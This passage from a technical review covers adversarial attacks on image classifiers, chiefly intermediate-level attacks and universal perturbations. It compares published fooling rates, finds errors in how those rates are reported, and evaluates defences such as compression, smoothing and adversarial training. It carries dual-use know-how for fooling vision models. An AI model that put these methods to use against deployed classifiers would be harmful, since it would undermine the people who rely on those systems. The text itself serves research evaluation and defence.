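A second version replaces the dot product with separate terms for length and direction, balanced by a weight. It lowered the accuracy of three target networks by only about one point more than the first version did, and the best weight differed for each network.

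### Picking the layer from disturbance curves

The choice of layer affects how well ILA transfers, and an attacker in a black-box test can't try each one on the target. Huang and colleagues select it on the surrogate alone:

1. Run ILA once for each candidate layer.
2. For each resulting image, calculate ‖d″‖₂ / ‖d′‖₂ at every layer of the surrogate and plot the values as a curve.
3. Choose the deepest candidate layer whose curve still has a peak.

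A ratio of 2 at a layer means that ILA disturbed that layer twice as much as the original attack did. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the last peak came from attacking the third of the network's four groups of residual blocks. Attacking this layer also gave the best transfer to all three other networks.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for preferring fairly deep layers. As depth increases, the direction of the original attack gets closer to one that fools many networks, and the rest of the network becomes closer to linear, which suits a fixed direction. In the last few layers, however, the surrogate's decision boundary becomes straighter than the boundary that different networks share, so the fixed direction fits the surrogate too closely.

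They tested the first effect by replacing x′ with an image that fooled all four networks. As they had predicted, this helped a lot at early layers and very little at late ones. To study the last layers, they inserted three extra linear layers near the end of ResNet18. ILA's performance declined more slowly when non-linearities followed these layers than when none did.

The rule is less reliable on GoogLeNet. It selects the first inception block of the last stage, but when the starting attack used repeated gradient steps, with or without momentum, the best layer was the pooling layer after the second block. Choosing the wrong layer weakened the attack by at most 1.3 points of accuracy in these cases, but by up to 7.3 points with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a different output loss.

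### What ILA gains

The main CIFAR-10 experiments give each method 20 steps in all. The original attack uses all 20, while ILA uses ten steps of that attack to compute x′ and ten of its own. I-FGSM is the fast gradient sign method repeated without momentum. The figures are the accuracies that remain on images attacked through ResNet18, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Target | I-FGSM | I-FGSM, then ILA | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM, then ILA |
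|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (white-box) | 3.3% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| SENet18 | 44.4% | 27.5% | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 45.8% | 27.7% | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 35.8% | 45.1% | 37.7% |

ILA lowers accuracy on the other networks by 17 to 23 points when applied after I-FGSM, but by only 3 to 7 points when applied after MI-FGSM. It also weakens the attack on ResNet18 itself. A tester who cares about the white-box result would do better with a deeper layer, which lowered ResNet18's accuracy to 1.8%.

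On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and started from two attacks designed to transfer. ILA cut the accuracy of Inception-v4 from 50.2% to 26.7% when applied after DI²-FGSM, which randomly transforms its inputs, and from 21.5% to 16.3% when applied after TAP. They used an early convolutional layer, before the first inception block, and appear to have picked it by testing on the target networks. An attacker who had to choose the layer from the disturbance curves might gain less.

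### Learning from every step of the first attack

ILA uses only the final image of the original attack. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, use the earlier steps too. At each step t they record the displacement dₜ at the chosen layer, scaled to length 1, and the output loss Jₜ. They then fit a vector w that predicts the loss from the displacement:

minimise Σₜ (w · dₜ − Jₜ)² + λ‖w‖₂²

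The second term keeps w small, and λ sets the strength of that term. The attack then maximises w · d(δ), so w replaces ILA's fixed direction. If the original attack has only one step, the two methods are the same.

When λ is very large, w points in the direction of J₁d₁ + J₂d₂ + …, the sum of the displacements weighted by their losses. Suppose two steps give displacements of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with losses of 1 and 2. The weighted sum is (2.2, 1.6), while ILA would follow (0.6, 0.8) alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, an infinite λ gave an average success rate of 79.38% and the best finite value gave 79.55%. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from the weighted sum rather than the regression.

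Li and colleagues also found that I-FGSM on its own transferred better with more steps, but ILA worked best when guided by the result of about ten I-FGSM steps, and less well when guided by more. They suggest that the later steps fit the surrogate too closely.

Their ImageNet tests used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten other networks as targets, with a limit of 0.03 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 8 on the usual scale. The average success rates were:

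| Original attack | Alone | With ILA | With the 2020 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.3% | 56.5% | 60.4% |
| PGD | 29.0% | 57.6% | 60.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 34.9% | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 42.9% | 62.9% | 64.2% |

Going from no feature objective to ILA raises the success rate much more than going from ILA to its successor. With I-FGSM and a limit of 0.1, the successor's lead over ILA shrank from 4.0 points to 0.2, because both methods already succeeded about 95% of the time. Momentum improves an attack used on its own, but the attack with momentum is the worst of the four guides. These success rates cover only images that the target models had classified correctly, so they aren't directly comparable with fooling rates.

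### One layer or many

FDA and TAP act on many layers, while ILA and its successor act on one. TAP, from 2018, maximises displacement throughout the network, but it also includes an output loss and a term that smooths the disturbance. In the table above, I-FGSM followed by ILA beats TAP alone by almost 14 points. This is evidence for using a single layer, though ILA's guide direction or TAP's extra terms could also explain the difference. The strongest results in the table come from using TAP to find a direction and a single-layer attack to extend it.

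Later methods have mostly refined what happens at one layer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, describes three of them:

- The Feature Importance-aware Attack weights each activation by an average gradient and minimises the weighted total. It thus estimates which features matter to the prediction, where FDA assumes that the high ones do.
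- The Neuron Attribution-based Attack has the same aim but estimates each unit's importance by adding up its effect along a path of inputs.
- Intermediate-Level Perturbation Decay mixes the clean image's features with the attacked image's, which weakens the disturbance at the middle layer while the attack computes its next step.

Single-layer objectives are more common among these image-specific attacks, and they did better in the comparisons from 2019 and 2020. Their popularity doesn't show that one layer is inherently better than several, because most of the progress has come from choosing a better direction or better weights, and an attacker could apply either at several depths. The best number of layers may also depend on the goal, since an attack that has to produce one particular wrong label can transfer better when it imitates that class at several layers.

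## Judging a reported attack: fooling rates, transfer and defences

A published fooling rate depends on the attack, the copy of the network, the pixel limit, the tuning and any defence. For one of the methods below, two papers report rates 27 percentage points apart on the same network at the same limit.

### White-box fooling rates

These are white-box rates on the ImageNet validation set with a limit of 10. GD-UAP has two columns because Liu and colleagues reran it for their comparison with TRM-UAP. The first column shows the original version with noise images.

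| Network | Random noise | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP, original | GD-UAP, rerun | TRM-UAP | PSP-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet or CaffeNet | 12.9% | 80.9% | 87.0% | 85.2% | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 47.1% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 94.3% | 96.3% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 43.6% | 64.7% | 87.3% | 91.4% | 94.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | not given | 37.3% | 46.0% | 67.5% | 85.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 56.4% | 71.4% | 45.9% | 85.3% | 81.4% |
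| Average | 9.8% | – | 64.7% | 70.9% | 86.4% | 90.0% |

In the first row, the first three columns give results for CaffeNet and the others for AlexNet, although later papers copy the Fast Feature Fool figure into a column headed "AlexNet".

PSP-UAP has the highest average, but its lead over TRM-UAP comes entirely from ResNet-152. On the other four networks, PSP-UAP averages 91.0%, TRM-UAP 91.1% and the data-free version of AT-UAP 91.7%. The 18-point gain on ResNet-152 is real, since it far exceeds the spread between runs, which Lee and colleagues put at 1.7 points for PSP-UAP.

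A low white-box fooling rate can result from a weak attack rather than a robust network. In the original GD-UAP results, the perturbation computed on ResNet-152 changed 37.3% of that network's labels, fewer than the perturbations computed on CaffeNet (38.6%) and VGG-F (40.7%). Seven years later, PSP-UAP changed 85.7% of the labels on the same architecture.

### Two sets of scores for GD-UAP

The rerun put GD-UAP well above the original figure from Mopuri and colleagues on VGG-16 but far below it on GoogLeNet. The choice of baseline therefore decides where TRM-UAP seems to help:

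| Network | TRM-UAP's gain over the original | TRM-UAP's gain over the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31.2 points | 4.3 points |
| GoogLeNet | 13.9 points | 39.5 points |

Rerunning GD-UAP in a matched setup normally gives a fairer baseline, and on the VGG networks the rerun suggests that most of the apparent progress since 2018 came from differences in setup. On GoogLeNet, however, the rerun scores 26 points below the original result, so it probably understates how well GD-UAP can perform. With the better of the two scores on each network, GD-UAP averages 76.4%, 10 points below TRM-UAP.

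Liu and colleagues' table overstates TRM-UAP's average lead over GD-UAP. It gives GD-UAP's average as 64.65%, but the five figures in that row average 70.88%, the value that Lee and colleagues print. The five original figures average 64.70%, so the wrong number may be left over from an earlier version of the table. Correcting it reduces the lead from 21.7 points to 15.5.

Figures copied from earlier papers can also be wrong. Mopuri and colleagues list fooling rates for the output-based attack of 2016 as 77.8% on VGG-16 and 80.8% on VGG-19, but the original figures on the validation set were 78.3% and 77.8%. The differences are small, but the VGG-19 figure of 77.8% may have been copied into the VGG-16 column.

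### The pixel limit

Fooling rates rise steeply with the limit on δ. Lee and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50 with three limits and averaged the rates over four networks, including ResNet-50 itself:

| Limit | TRM-UAP | PSP-UAP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.3% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 56.6% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 77.2% | 87.5% |

TRM-UAP's fooling rate with a perturbation limit of 16 is 13 points higher than PSP-UAP's with a limit of 10. Results for image-specific attacks are not comparable with the usual universal ones, because image-specific attacks often use a limit of 16 and also compute a new perturbation for every image.

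TRM-UAP was a weak baseline on MobileNet-v3 in the same experiment. Its white-box rate was 79.7% with a limit of 8 but only 73.1% with a limit of 10. Every perturbation allowed at 8 is also allowed at 10, so a thorough search could not do worse at the higher limit. The two methods were nearly tied at 8, with PSP-UAP on 79.9%, but PSP-UAP led by 17 points at 10. Lee and colleagues had tried to find good settings for TRM-UAP on this network, which shows how hard it is to tune someone else's attack.

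Perturbations held to the same limit can also differ in how visible they are. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns can be visible in images with large plain areas, such as a clear sky.

### Transfer between networks

Black-box fooling rates have improved more steadily than white-box ones. The transfer tables for all four methods share four architectures, counting AlexNet and CaffeNet as one, which gives 12 pairs of different source and target networks. The average rate over these pairs was 39.1% for Mopuri and Garg's Fast Feature Fool, 47.4% for the original GD-UAP, 61.9% for TRM-UAP and 70.8% for PSP-UAP.

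Lee and colleagues also compared PSP-UAP with two attacks that use ImageNet training photographs: SGA-UAP, which combines the gradients from many small batches of images, and the version of AT-UAP that uses real data. Each figure below is the average over the other four networks in the standard set:

| Surrogate | TRM-UAP | PSP-UAP | AT-UAP, photographs | SGA-UAP, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
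| AlexNet | 44.3% | 66.5% | 50.2% | 53.2% |
| VGG-16 | 63.1% | 70.5% | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| VGG-19 | 57.4% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.4% | 77.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.6% | 70.1% | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 70.4% | 60.4% | 63.9% |

PSP-UAP clearly leads on four surrogates without using photographs to compute its gradient. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate, SGA-UAP transfers best, and PSP-UAP and TRM-UAP are about equal. PSP-UAP does 5 points better than TRM-UAP against AlexNet and about 1 point worse against each of the other three targets, a difference within the spread between runs.

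An average meant to measure transfer should leave out the surrogate. The averages in the published tables include its white-box result, which changes the order of the methods. With that result included, TRM-UAP averages 72.8% on GoogLeNet, ahead of PSP-UAP at 72.4%, and SGA-UAP extends its lead with 75.9%.

Access to photographs still clearly helps when the attacker knows the target network. SGA-UAP, which uses photographs, has an average white-box fooling rate of 95.9%, 6 points above that of the data-free PSP-UAP. The claim that PSP-UAP outperforms attacks with access to data holds only for transfer to other networks.

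Transfer results also depend on the choice of target networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have nearly the same design, and a PSP-UAP perturbation computed on VGG-16 changed 92.6% of VGG-19's labels but an average of 63.1% on AlexNet, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. Including both VGG networks in the standard set therefore makes every attack computed on either one look more transferable.

PSP-UAP also transferred better than TRM-UAP on four additional networks. The gap was 17 points when the perturbations were computed on DenseNet-121, but only 3 when they were computed on Inception-v3. AT-UAP is missing from this comparison because its code was not public.

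### Rows and columns in TRM-UAP's transfer table

Liu and colleagues caption their transfer table with targets in the rows and surrogates in the columns. Lee and colleagues reprint the same numbers with surrogates in the rows. The overall average is 60.0% either way, but the ranking of surrogates is reversed:

| Network used as surrogate | If rows are surrogates | If columns are surrogates |
|---|---|---|
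| GoogLeNet | 69.6% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.4% | 48.7% |
| VGG-16 | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| VGG-19 | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| AlexNet | 44.3% | 51.8% |

GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 are the two best surrogates if the rows are surrogates and the two worst if the columns are, so a tester would pick or avoid GoogLeNet depending on the reading. TRM-UAP leaves out the most layers from its positive term on these two networks, so the weak evidence that leaving out deep layers helps transfer also depends on the reading. PSP-UAP would trail TRM-UAP by 6 to 8 points on the two VGG surrogates, instead of leading it, if the caption were right.

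The caption is probably wrong. Lee and colleagues ran TRM-UAP on four other surrogates and tested the results on the five standard networks. The VGG networks were the easiest targets with every surrogate. ResNet-152 was the hardest target with three surrogates and the second hardest with the fourth, its close relative ResNet-50. The disputed table fits this pattern only if its columns are targets. The two VGG columns then have by far the highest averages, and ResNet-152 has one of the two lowest. If the rows were targets, ResNet-152 would be the second easiest network to fool.

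The confusion may come from older terminology. In the GD-UAP paper, Mopuri and colleagues use "target model" for the network on which they compute a perturbation. Most later authors would call that network the surrogate.

### The activation objective in a shared setup

Cross-method tables compare whole attack procedures, including the backgrounds, tuning and optimiser. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) changed only the objective in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, using 20,000 ImageNet training images, the same optimiser and a perturbation limit of 10 throughout. Their tables call the activation objective Fast Feature Fool, but its formula uses the L2 norms of GD-UAP.

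| Objective | White-box average, three networks | Transfer from ResNet-50 | Transfer from VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-product of activations | 90.0% | 35.1% | 45.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 94.2% | 59.9% | 52.8% |
| Cosine similarity of class scores | 96.1% | 71.3% | 64.1% |

With the same photographs available to all three, the activation objective is the weakest in every column, and it transfers particularly badly from ResNet-50. PSP-UAP's good transfer is therefore unlikely to come from the objective alone. The shared setup may put activation objectives at some disadvantage, because the printed algorithm does not include GD-UAP's rescaling of saturated perturbations.

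Weng and colleagues also used each objective to train a generator that produces a separate perturbation for every image. With the activation objective, transfer from ResNet-50 rose from 35.1% to 73.7%. Part of that increase must come from adapting to each image, but the objective and surrogate were the same, so the 39-point difference is a good reason not to credit a new objective with gains that came from a new framework.

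In these tests, GoogLeNet was hard to fool with perturbations made on other networks, and Weng and colleagues suggest building robust networks from inception modules. Later results do not support this advice. Perturbations that PSP-UAP made on other networks changed 66% of GoogLeNet's labels on average, compared with 62% for ResNet-152 and 56% for AlexNet.

Simple editing can raise a perturbation's fooling rate. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, started with a finished output-based perturbation that had a fooling rate of 80.3% on ResNet-50. They cut out one sixteenth of it, where the texture looked most like coral, and pasted four copies into the centre. This raised the rate to 84.3% without further optimisation. Gains of this size are therefore weak evidence for the theory offered to explain them.

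### Filters in front of GoogLeNet

A simple defence is to process every image before the network classifies it. Mopuri and colleagues tested several such defences on GoogLeNet. JPEG compression discards fine detail, especially at lower quality settings. Bilateral smoothing averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, which removes faint patterns but keeps edges. Bit reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. The last defence in the table, a perturbation rectifying network, is a small network trained to remove universal perturbations.

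| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, GD-UAP with noise | Fooling rate, output-based attack of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 71.4% | 78.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75% | 67.5% | 51.2% | 42.6% |
| JPEG, quality 50% | 64.2% | 41.8% | 31.4% |
| Bilateral smoothing | 60.3% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Bit reduction, 8 levels | 63.2% | 61.3% | 69.6% |
| Bit reduction, 4 levels | 45.5% | 56.8% | 65.4% |
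| Rectifying network | 68.9% | 46.6% | 21.4% |

One way to weigh a defence's fooling rate against its clean accuracy is to subtract the first from the second. If the clean and attacked images both pass through the defence, the result is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, because at worst every label the attack changed was correct. The bound is 38.8% for bilateral smoothing, 22.3% for both the rectifying network and stronger JPEG compression, and only 1.9% for rounding to eight levels. Mopuri and colleagues consider the strong filters' loss of accuracy unacceptable. That is reasonable for a system that rarely faces an attack, but bilateral smoothing gives the best protection of the defences they tested on GoogLeNet.

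Bit reduction gives poor results because rounding makes the perturbation coarser without weakening it on average. With eight levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 apart. If δ adds 10 to a value, the sum usually rounds to the same level as the original value, but in about 27% of cases it rounds one level higher. The average change is therefore 0.27 × 36, or about 10.

The rectifying network almost fully counters the attack it was trained on, but it is much less effective against GD-UAP. With training photographs as backgrounds, GD-UAP still changed 52.5% of the labels. A defence trained on one family of perturbations can miss another, so its best result is weak evidence of how well it will handle an unfamiliar attack.

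Mopuri and colleagues repeated the JPEG and smoothing tests on six networks. Bilateral smoothing cut GD-UAP's fooling rates to between 21.5% and 35.8%. Their table gives accuracy losses as a share of each network's original accuracy, so the 13.5% for GoogLeNet is a drop of 9.5 percentage points. The fooling rates listed under JPEG for VGG-19 and ResNet-152, 64.7% and 37.3%, are the same as those without a defence. Either compression had no effect on these two networks, which would be odd given the results for the other four, or someone copied the wrong numbers.

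JPEG compression lowers the fooling rates of PSP-UAP and TRM-UAP by about the same amount. For perturbations computed on ResNet-152, the average fooling rate over the five standard networks fell from 79.3% to 64.1% for PSP-UAP and from 65.8% to 50.2% for TRM-UAP. PSP-UAP's lead after compression therefore reflects its higher initial rate rather than greater resistance to compression.

All these tests use perturbations computed without the defence in place. An attacker who knows about a filter can include it in the optimisation, so the rates measure protection only against attackers who don't account for the defence.

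### Limiting the amplification of each layer

An activation attack relies on layers that enlarge a small disturbance, so a network whose layers amplify less should be harder to attack. The bound behind IntriUAP also applies here. A network can amplify a disturbance by at most the product of its layers' limits, and that product grows quickly with depth. With sixteen layers, a limit of 2 per layer allows a total amplification of 65,536, while a limit of 1.1 allows only 4.6.

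The network has to learn under the limit, so that it separates the classes by wide margins despite amplifying little. Shrinking the weights of a trained network would not help. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 10 cuts its amplification tenfold, but it also divides all the class scores by 10, so every image keeps the same label with or without δ, and the fooling rate stays the same.

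Low amplification does not guarantee safety either. A δ with all 150,528 values at the limit has a length of about 3,880, or 15.2 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even with a total amplification of 1, the difference between two class scores could change by up to √2 × 15.2, or 21.5. The bound would guarantee an unchanged prediction only for images whose top class leads by more than 21.5.

Mopuri and colleagues tested the idea on a hybrid network. Its first layers are a scattering transform, a set of fixed filters that cannot amplify a disturbance, and the rest are ordinary residual blocks. Its accuracy is similar to that of ResNet-18 and VGG-13, so the protection costs little. The black-box fooling rates were:

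| Surrogate and target | δ alone | With noise | With training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 to hybrid | 28.9% | 31.0% | 33.9% |
| VGG-13 to ResNet-18 | 35.1% | 39.1% | 43.9% |
| ResNet-18 to hybrid | 25.3% | 27.8% | 39.4% |
| ResNet-18 to VGG-13 | 37.8% | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The hybrid network's rates are 12.5 points lower on average. This is consistent with the theory but does not isolate the effect of amplification, because the hybrid also has a very different structure from both surrogates, and perturbations usually transfer less well between dissimilar networks. A white-box test would have separated the two explanations, but Mopuri and colleagues did not run one because the gradient of the scattering transform is difficult to compute.

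### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training shows the network attacked images during training, with their correct labels. Weng and colleagues took the universal perturbations they had computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 and applied them to versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways:

| Defence | Log-product of activations | Cross-entropy | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 78.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% |
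| Purifier network | 46.5% | 17.9% | 23.2% |
| Training on mixed augmentations (AugMix) | 41.2% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| Training on stylised and ordinary images | 28.8% | 66.2% | 74.4% |
| Adversarial training, max-norm limit 0.5 | 14.3% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| Adversarial training, max-norm limit 1 | 10.5% | 12.6% | 12.8% |

Adversarial training with a limit of 1 lowers the fooling rates of all three attacks to roughly that of random noise on ordinary networks. The attack perturbations have a limit of 10. The training limits appear to be on the same 0 to 255 scale, and if so, the network learned to resist changes up to ten times larger than those it trained on. The comparison gives only fooling rates, so it does not show how the training affects accuracy on clean images.

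The purifier, a separate network designed to restore the clean image before classification, reverses the usual ranking of the attacks because it removes output-based perturbations much better than activation-based ones. When Weng and colleagues computed the perturbations from COCO photographs instead of ImageNet ones, the activation objective again had the highest fooling rate, 48.3%. The result for AugMix is less stable, since the same change of photographs lowered the activation objective's rate from 41.2% to 26.0%.

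Newer activation attacks do not do much better against adversarial training. Lee and colleagues tested versions of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 that had been trained on adversarial images computed from several other networks. PSP-UAP changed 19.8% of the labels on the first and 13.1% on the second, while TRM-UAP changed 17.0% and 11.5%.

These are all black-box tests, so an attacker with full access to an adversarially trained network might still be able to compute a stronger universal perturbation for it.

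### Democratic Training

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, base a defence on how hidden layers behave under attack. They apply a softmax to a layer's activations, which turns them into positive numbers p₁ to p_N that add up to 1, and compute the entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_N log p_N)

Entropy is high when many units respond equally and low when a few dominate. Activations of (1, 1, 1, 1) give an entropy of 1.39, and (5, 1, 1, 1) gives 0.26. Targeted universal perturbations, which push images towards one chosen class, made entropy much lower than for clean images in the deep layers but hardly changed it in the shallow layers.

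The defence fine-tunes an existing network on at most 5% of its training images:

1. Take a batch of clean images and, by gradient steps within the pixel limit, perturb each one so that the entropy of a deep layer falls.
2. Compute the cross-entropy of these low-entropy images with their correct labels, and do the same for the clean images.
3. Update the network's weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

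The network learns not to rely on a few dominant features. This training uses no universal perturbations, so, unlike the rectifying network, the defence does not depend on one type of attack.

Across seven networks, the share of images with targeted perturbations that were classified as the chosen class fell from 79.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, while clean accuracy fell by about 2 points. Adversarial training with TRADES gave higher accuracy on attacked images (81.6%) but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

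The fooling rates in the rest of the literature are untargeted, and against untargeted perturbations the defence is weaker. Sun and colleagues report a fall from 90.7% to 30.0% on average over six networks. Three of those classify smaller datasets. On the three ImageNet networks the figures are:

| Network | Fooling rate before | Fooling rate after | Loss of clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
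| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| VGG-19 | 94.3% | 55.9% | 6.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 88.8% | 40.8% | 3.5 |

For VGG-19, more than half of the labels still change. On this network, Sun and colleagues found no clear difference in entropy between clean images and those with untargeted perturbations, which probably explains the weaker protection.

New targeted perturbations computed on the repaired networks succeeded on 23.6% of images on average, and on 40.9% for the weakest network. That is much lower than before the repair, but well above the 2.8% that the old perturbations achieved.

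None of the five attacks in these experiments maximises activations. Such an attack might be easy to suppress in this way, because larger activations tend to lower the entropy. For example, doubling activations of (2, 1, 1, 1) to (4, 2, 2, 2) lowers it from 1.27 to 0.92. But the activation-maximising attacks are untargeted, and the defence is weakest against untargeted attacks.

The same gap affects a more obvious defence, which clips unusually long feature vectors in the deep layers. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, it left the success rate of targeted perturbations at 55.9% and reduced clean accuracy by 7.3 points. Its designers intended it for attacks with visible patches. Clipping could be far more effective against a perturbation designed only to make responses large, and this would be easy to test.

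### ConvNeXt and vision transformers

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns networks from 2012 to 2017. Lee and colleagues include one small test on two designs from 2022, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer DeiT3. A vision transformer splits the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to share information among all of them, instead of sliding filters across feature maps.

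| Surrogate and attack | Rate on ConvNeXt-B | Rate on DeiT3 | Average on the five standard networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, TRM-UAP | 40.7% | 10.1% | 34.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B, PSP-UAP | 86.6% | 13.9% | 59.5% |
| DeiT3, TRM-UAP | 14.2% | 6.7% | 36.0% |
| DeiT3, PSP-UAP | 20.0% | 9.5% | 43.1% |

A modern convolutional design evidently does not protect a network by itself, since PSP-UAP does as well on ConvNeXt-B as on ResNet-152. Both attacks fail on DeiT3 even with full access, with fooling rates of 6.7% and 9.5%. Random noise achieves about the same rates on the older networks, but without a noise test on DeiT3 it is unclear whether the attacks added anything.

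In the last row, a perturbation that changes fewer than 10% of the labels on the network it was computed on changes 43% on the standard test set of five networks from 2012 to 2015. A good average on those five may be due more to their fragility than to the attack.

Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results to both attacks having been designed for convolutional networks, and they describe weak transfer to vision transformers as a problem for universal attacks in general. The failure does not prove that transformers are robust, because most of a transformer's computation takes place outside convolutions, and an objective built from convolution layers may measure the wrong part of the network.

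### Newer methods

PSP-UAP, from June 2025, seems to be the latest activation-maximising attack on image classifiers. The work on universal perturbations that followed has gone in other directions:

- Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, search for perturbations with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best candidates and needs no gradients. Such a search could in principle attack networks whose gradients are hard to compute, like the scattering hybrid.
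- *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that take several images at once. One part of its loss pushes the hidden states of a transformer's decoder layers away from their clean values, so it maximises displacement rather than activation. Other parts act on the model's answers and attention.
- *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* takes over TRM-UAP's jigsaw pictures and curriculum, but steers an image generator towards a chosen target picture instead of maximising its activations.

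Attacks that use photographs have also advanced. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) uses the same five networks and the same limit of 10, with either 10,000 or 500 training images, and treats SGA-UAP as the main method to improve on. Lee and colleagues do not compare PSP-UAP with this newer attack, and a comparison with SGA-UAP is no longer enough to support the claim that data-free attacks transfer best.

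### Checklist for a new claim

1. Check the pixel limit first, and compare only results with the same one.
2. Find the rate for random noise on the same network.
3. Look up each baseline in its original paper. If the rerun is much weaker, use the original figure as well.
4. Recalculate the averages, leaving out the surrogate when the claim is about transfer.
5. Remove the network with the largest gain and see whether the method still leads.
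6. Confirm which axis of a transfer table is the surrogate, using the text and an independent run if possible.
7. Ask which images the researchers used for tuning, and whether they chose new settings for every network.
8. For a defence, look for clean accuracy, untargeted results and an attack computed against the defended network.
9. Look for at least one recent convolutional network and one vision transformer among the targets.
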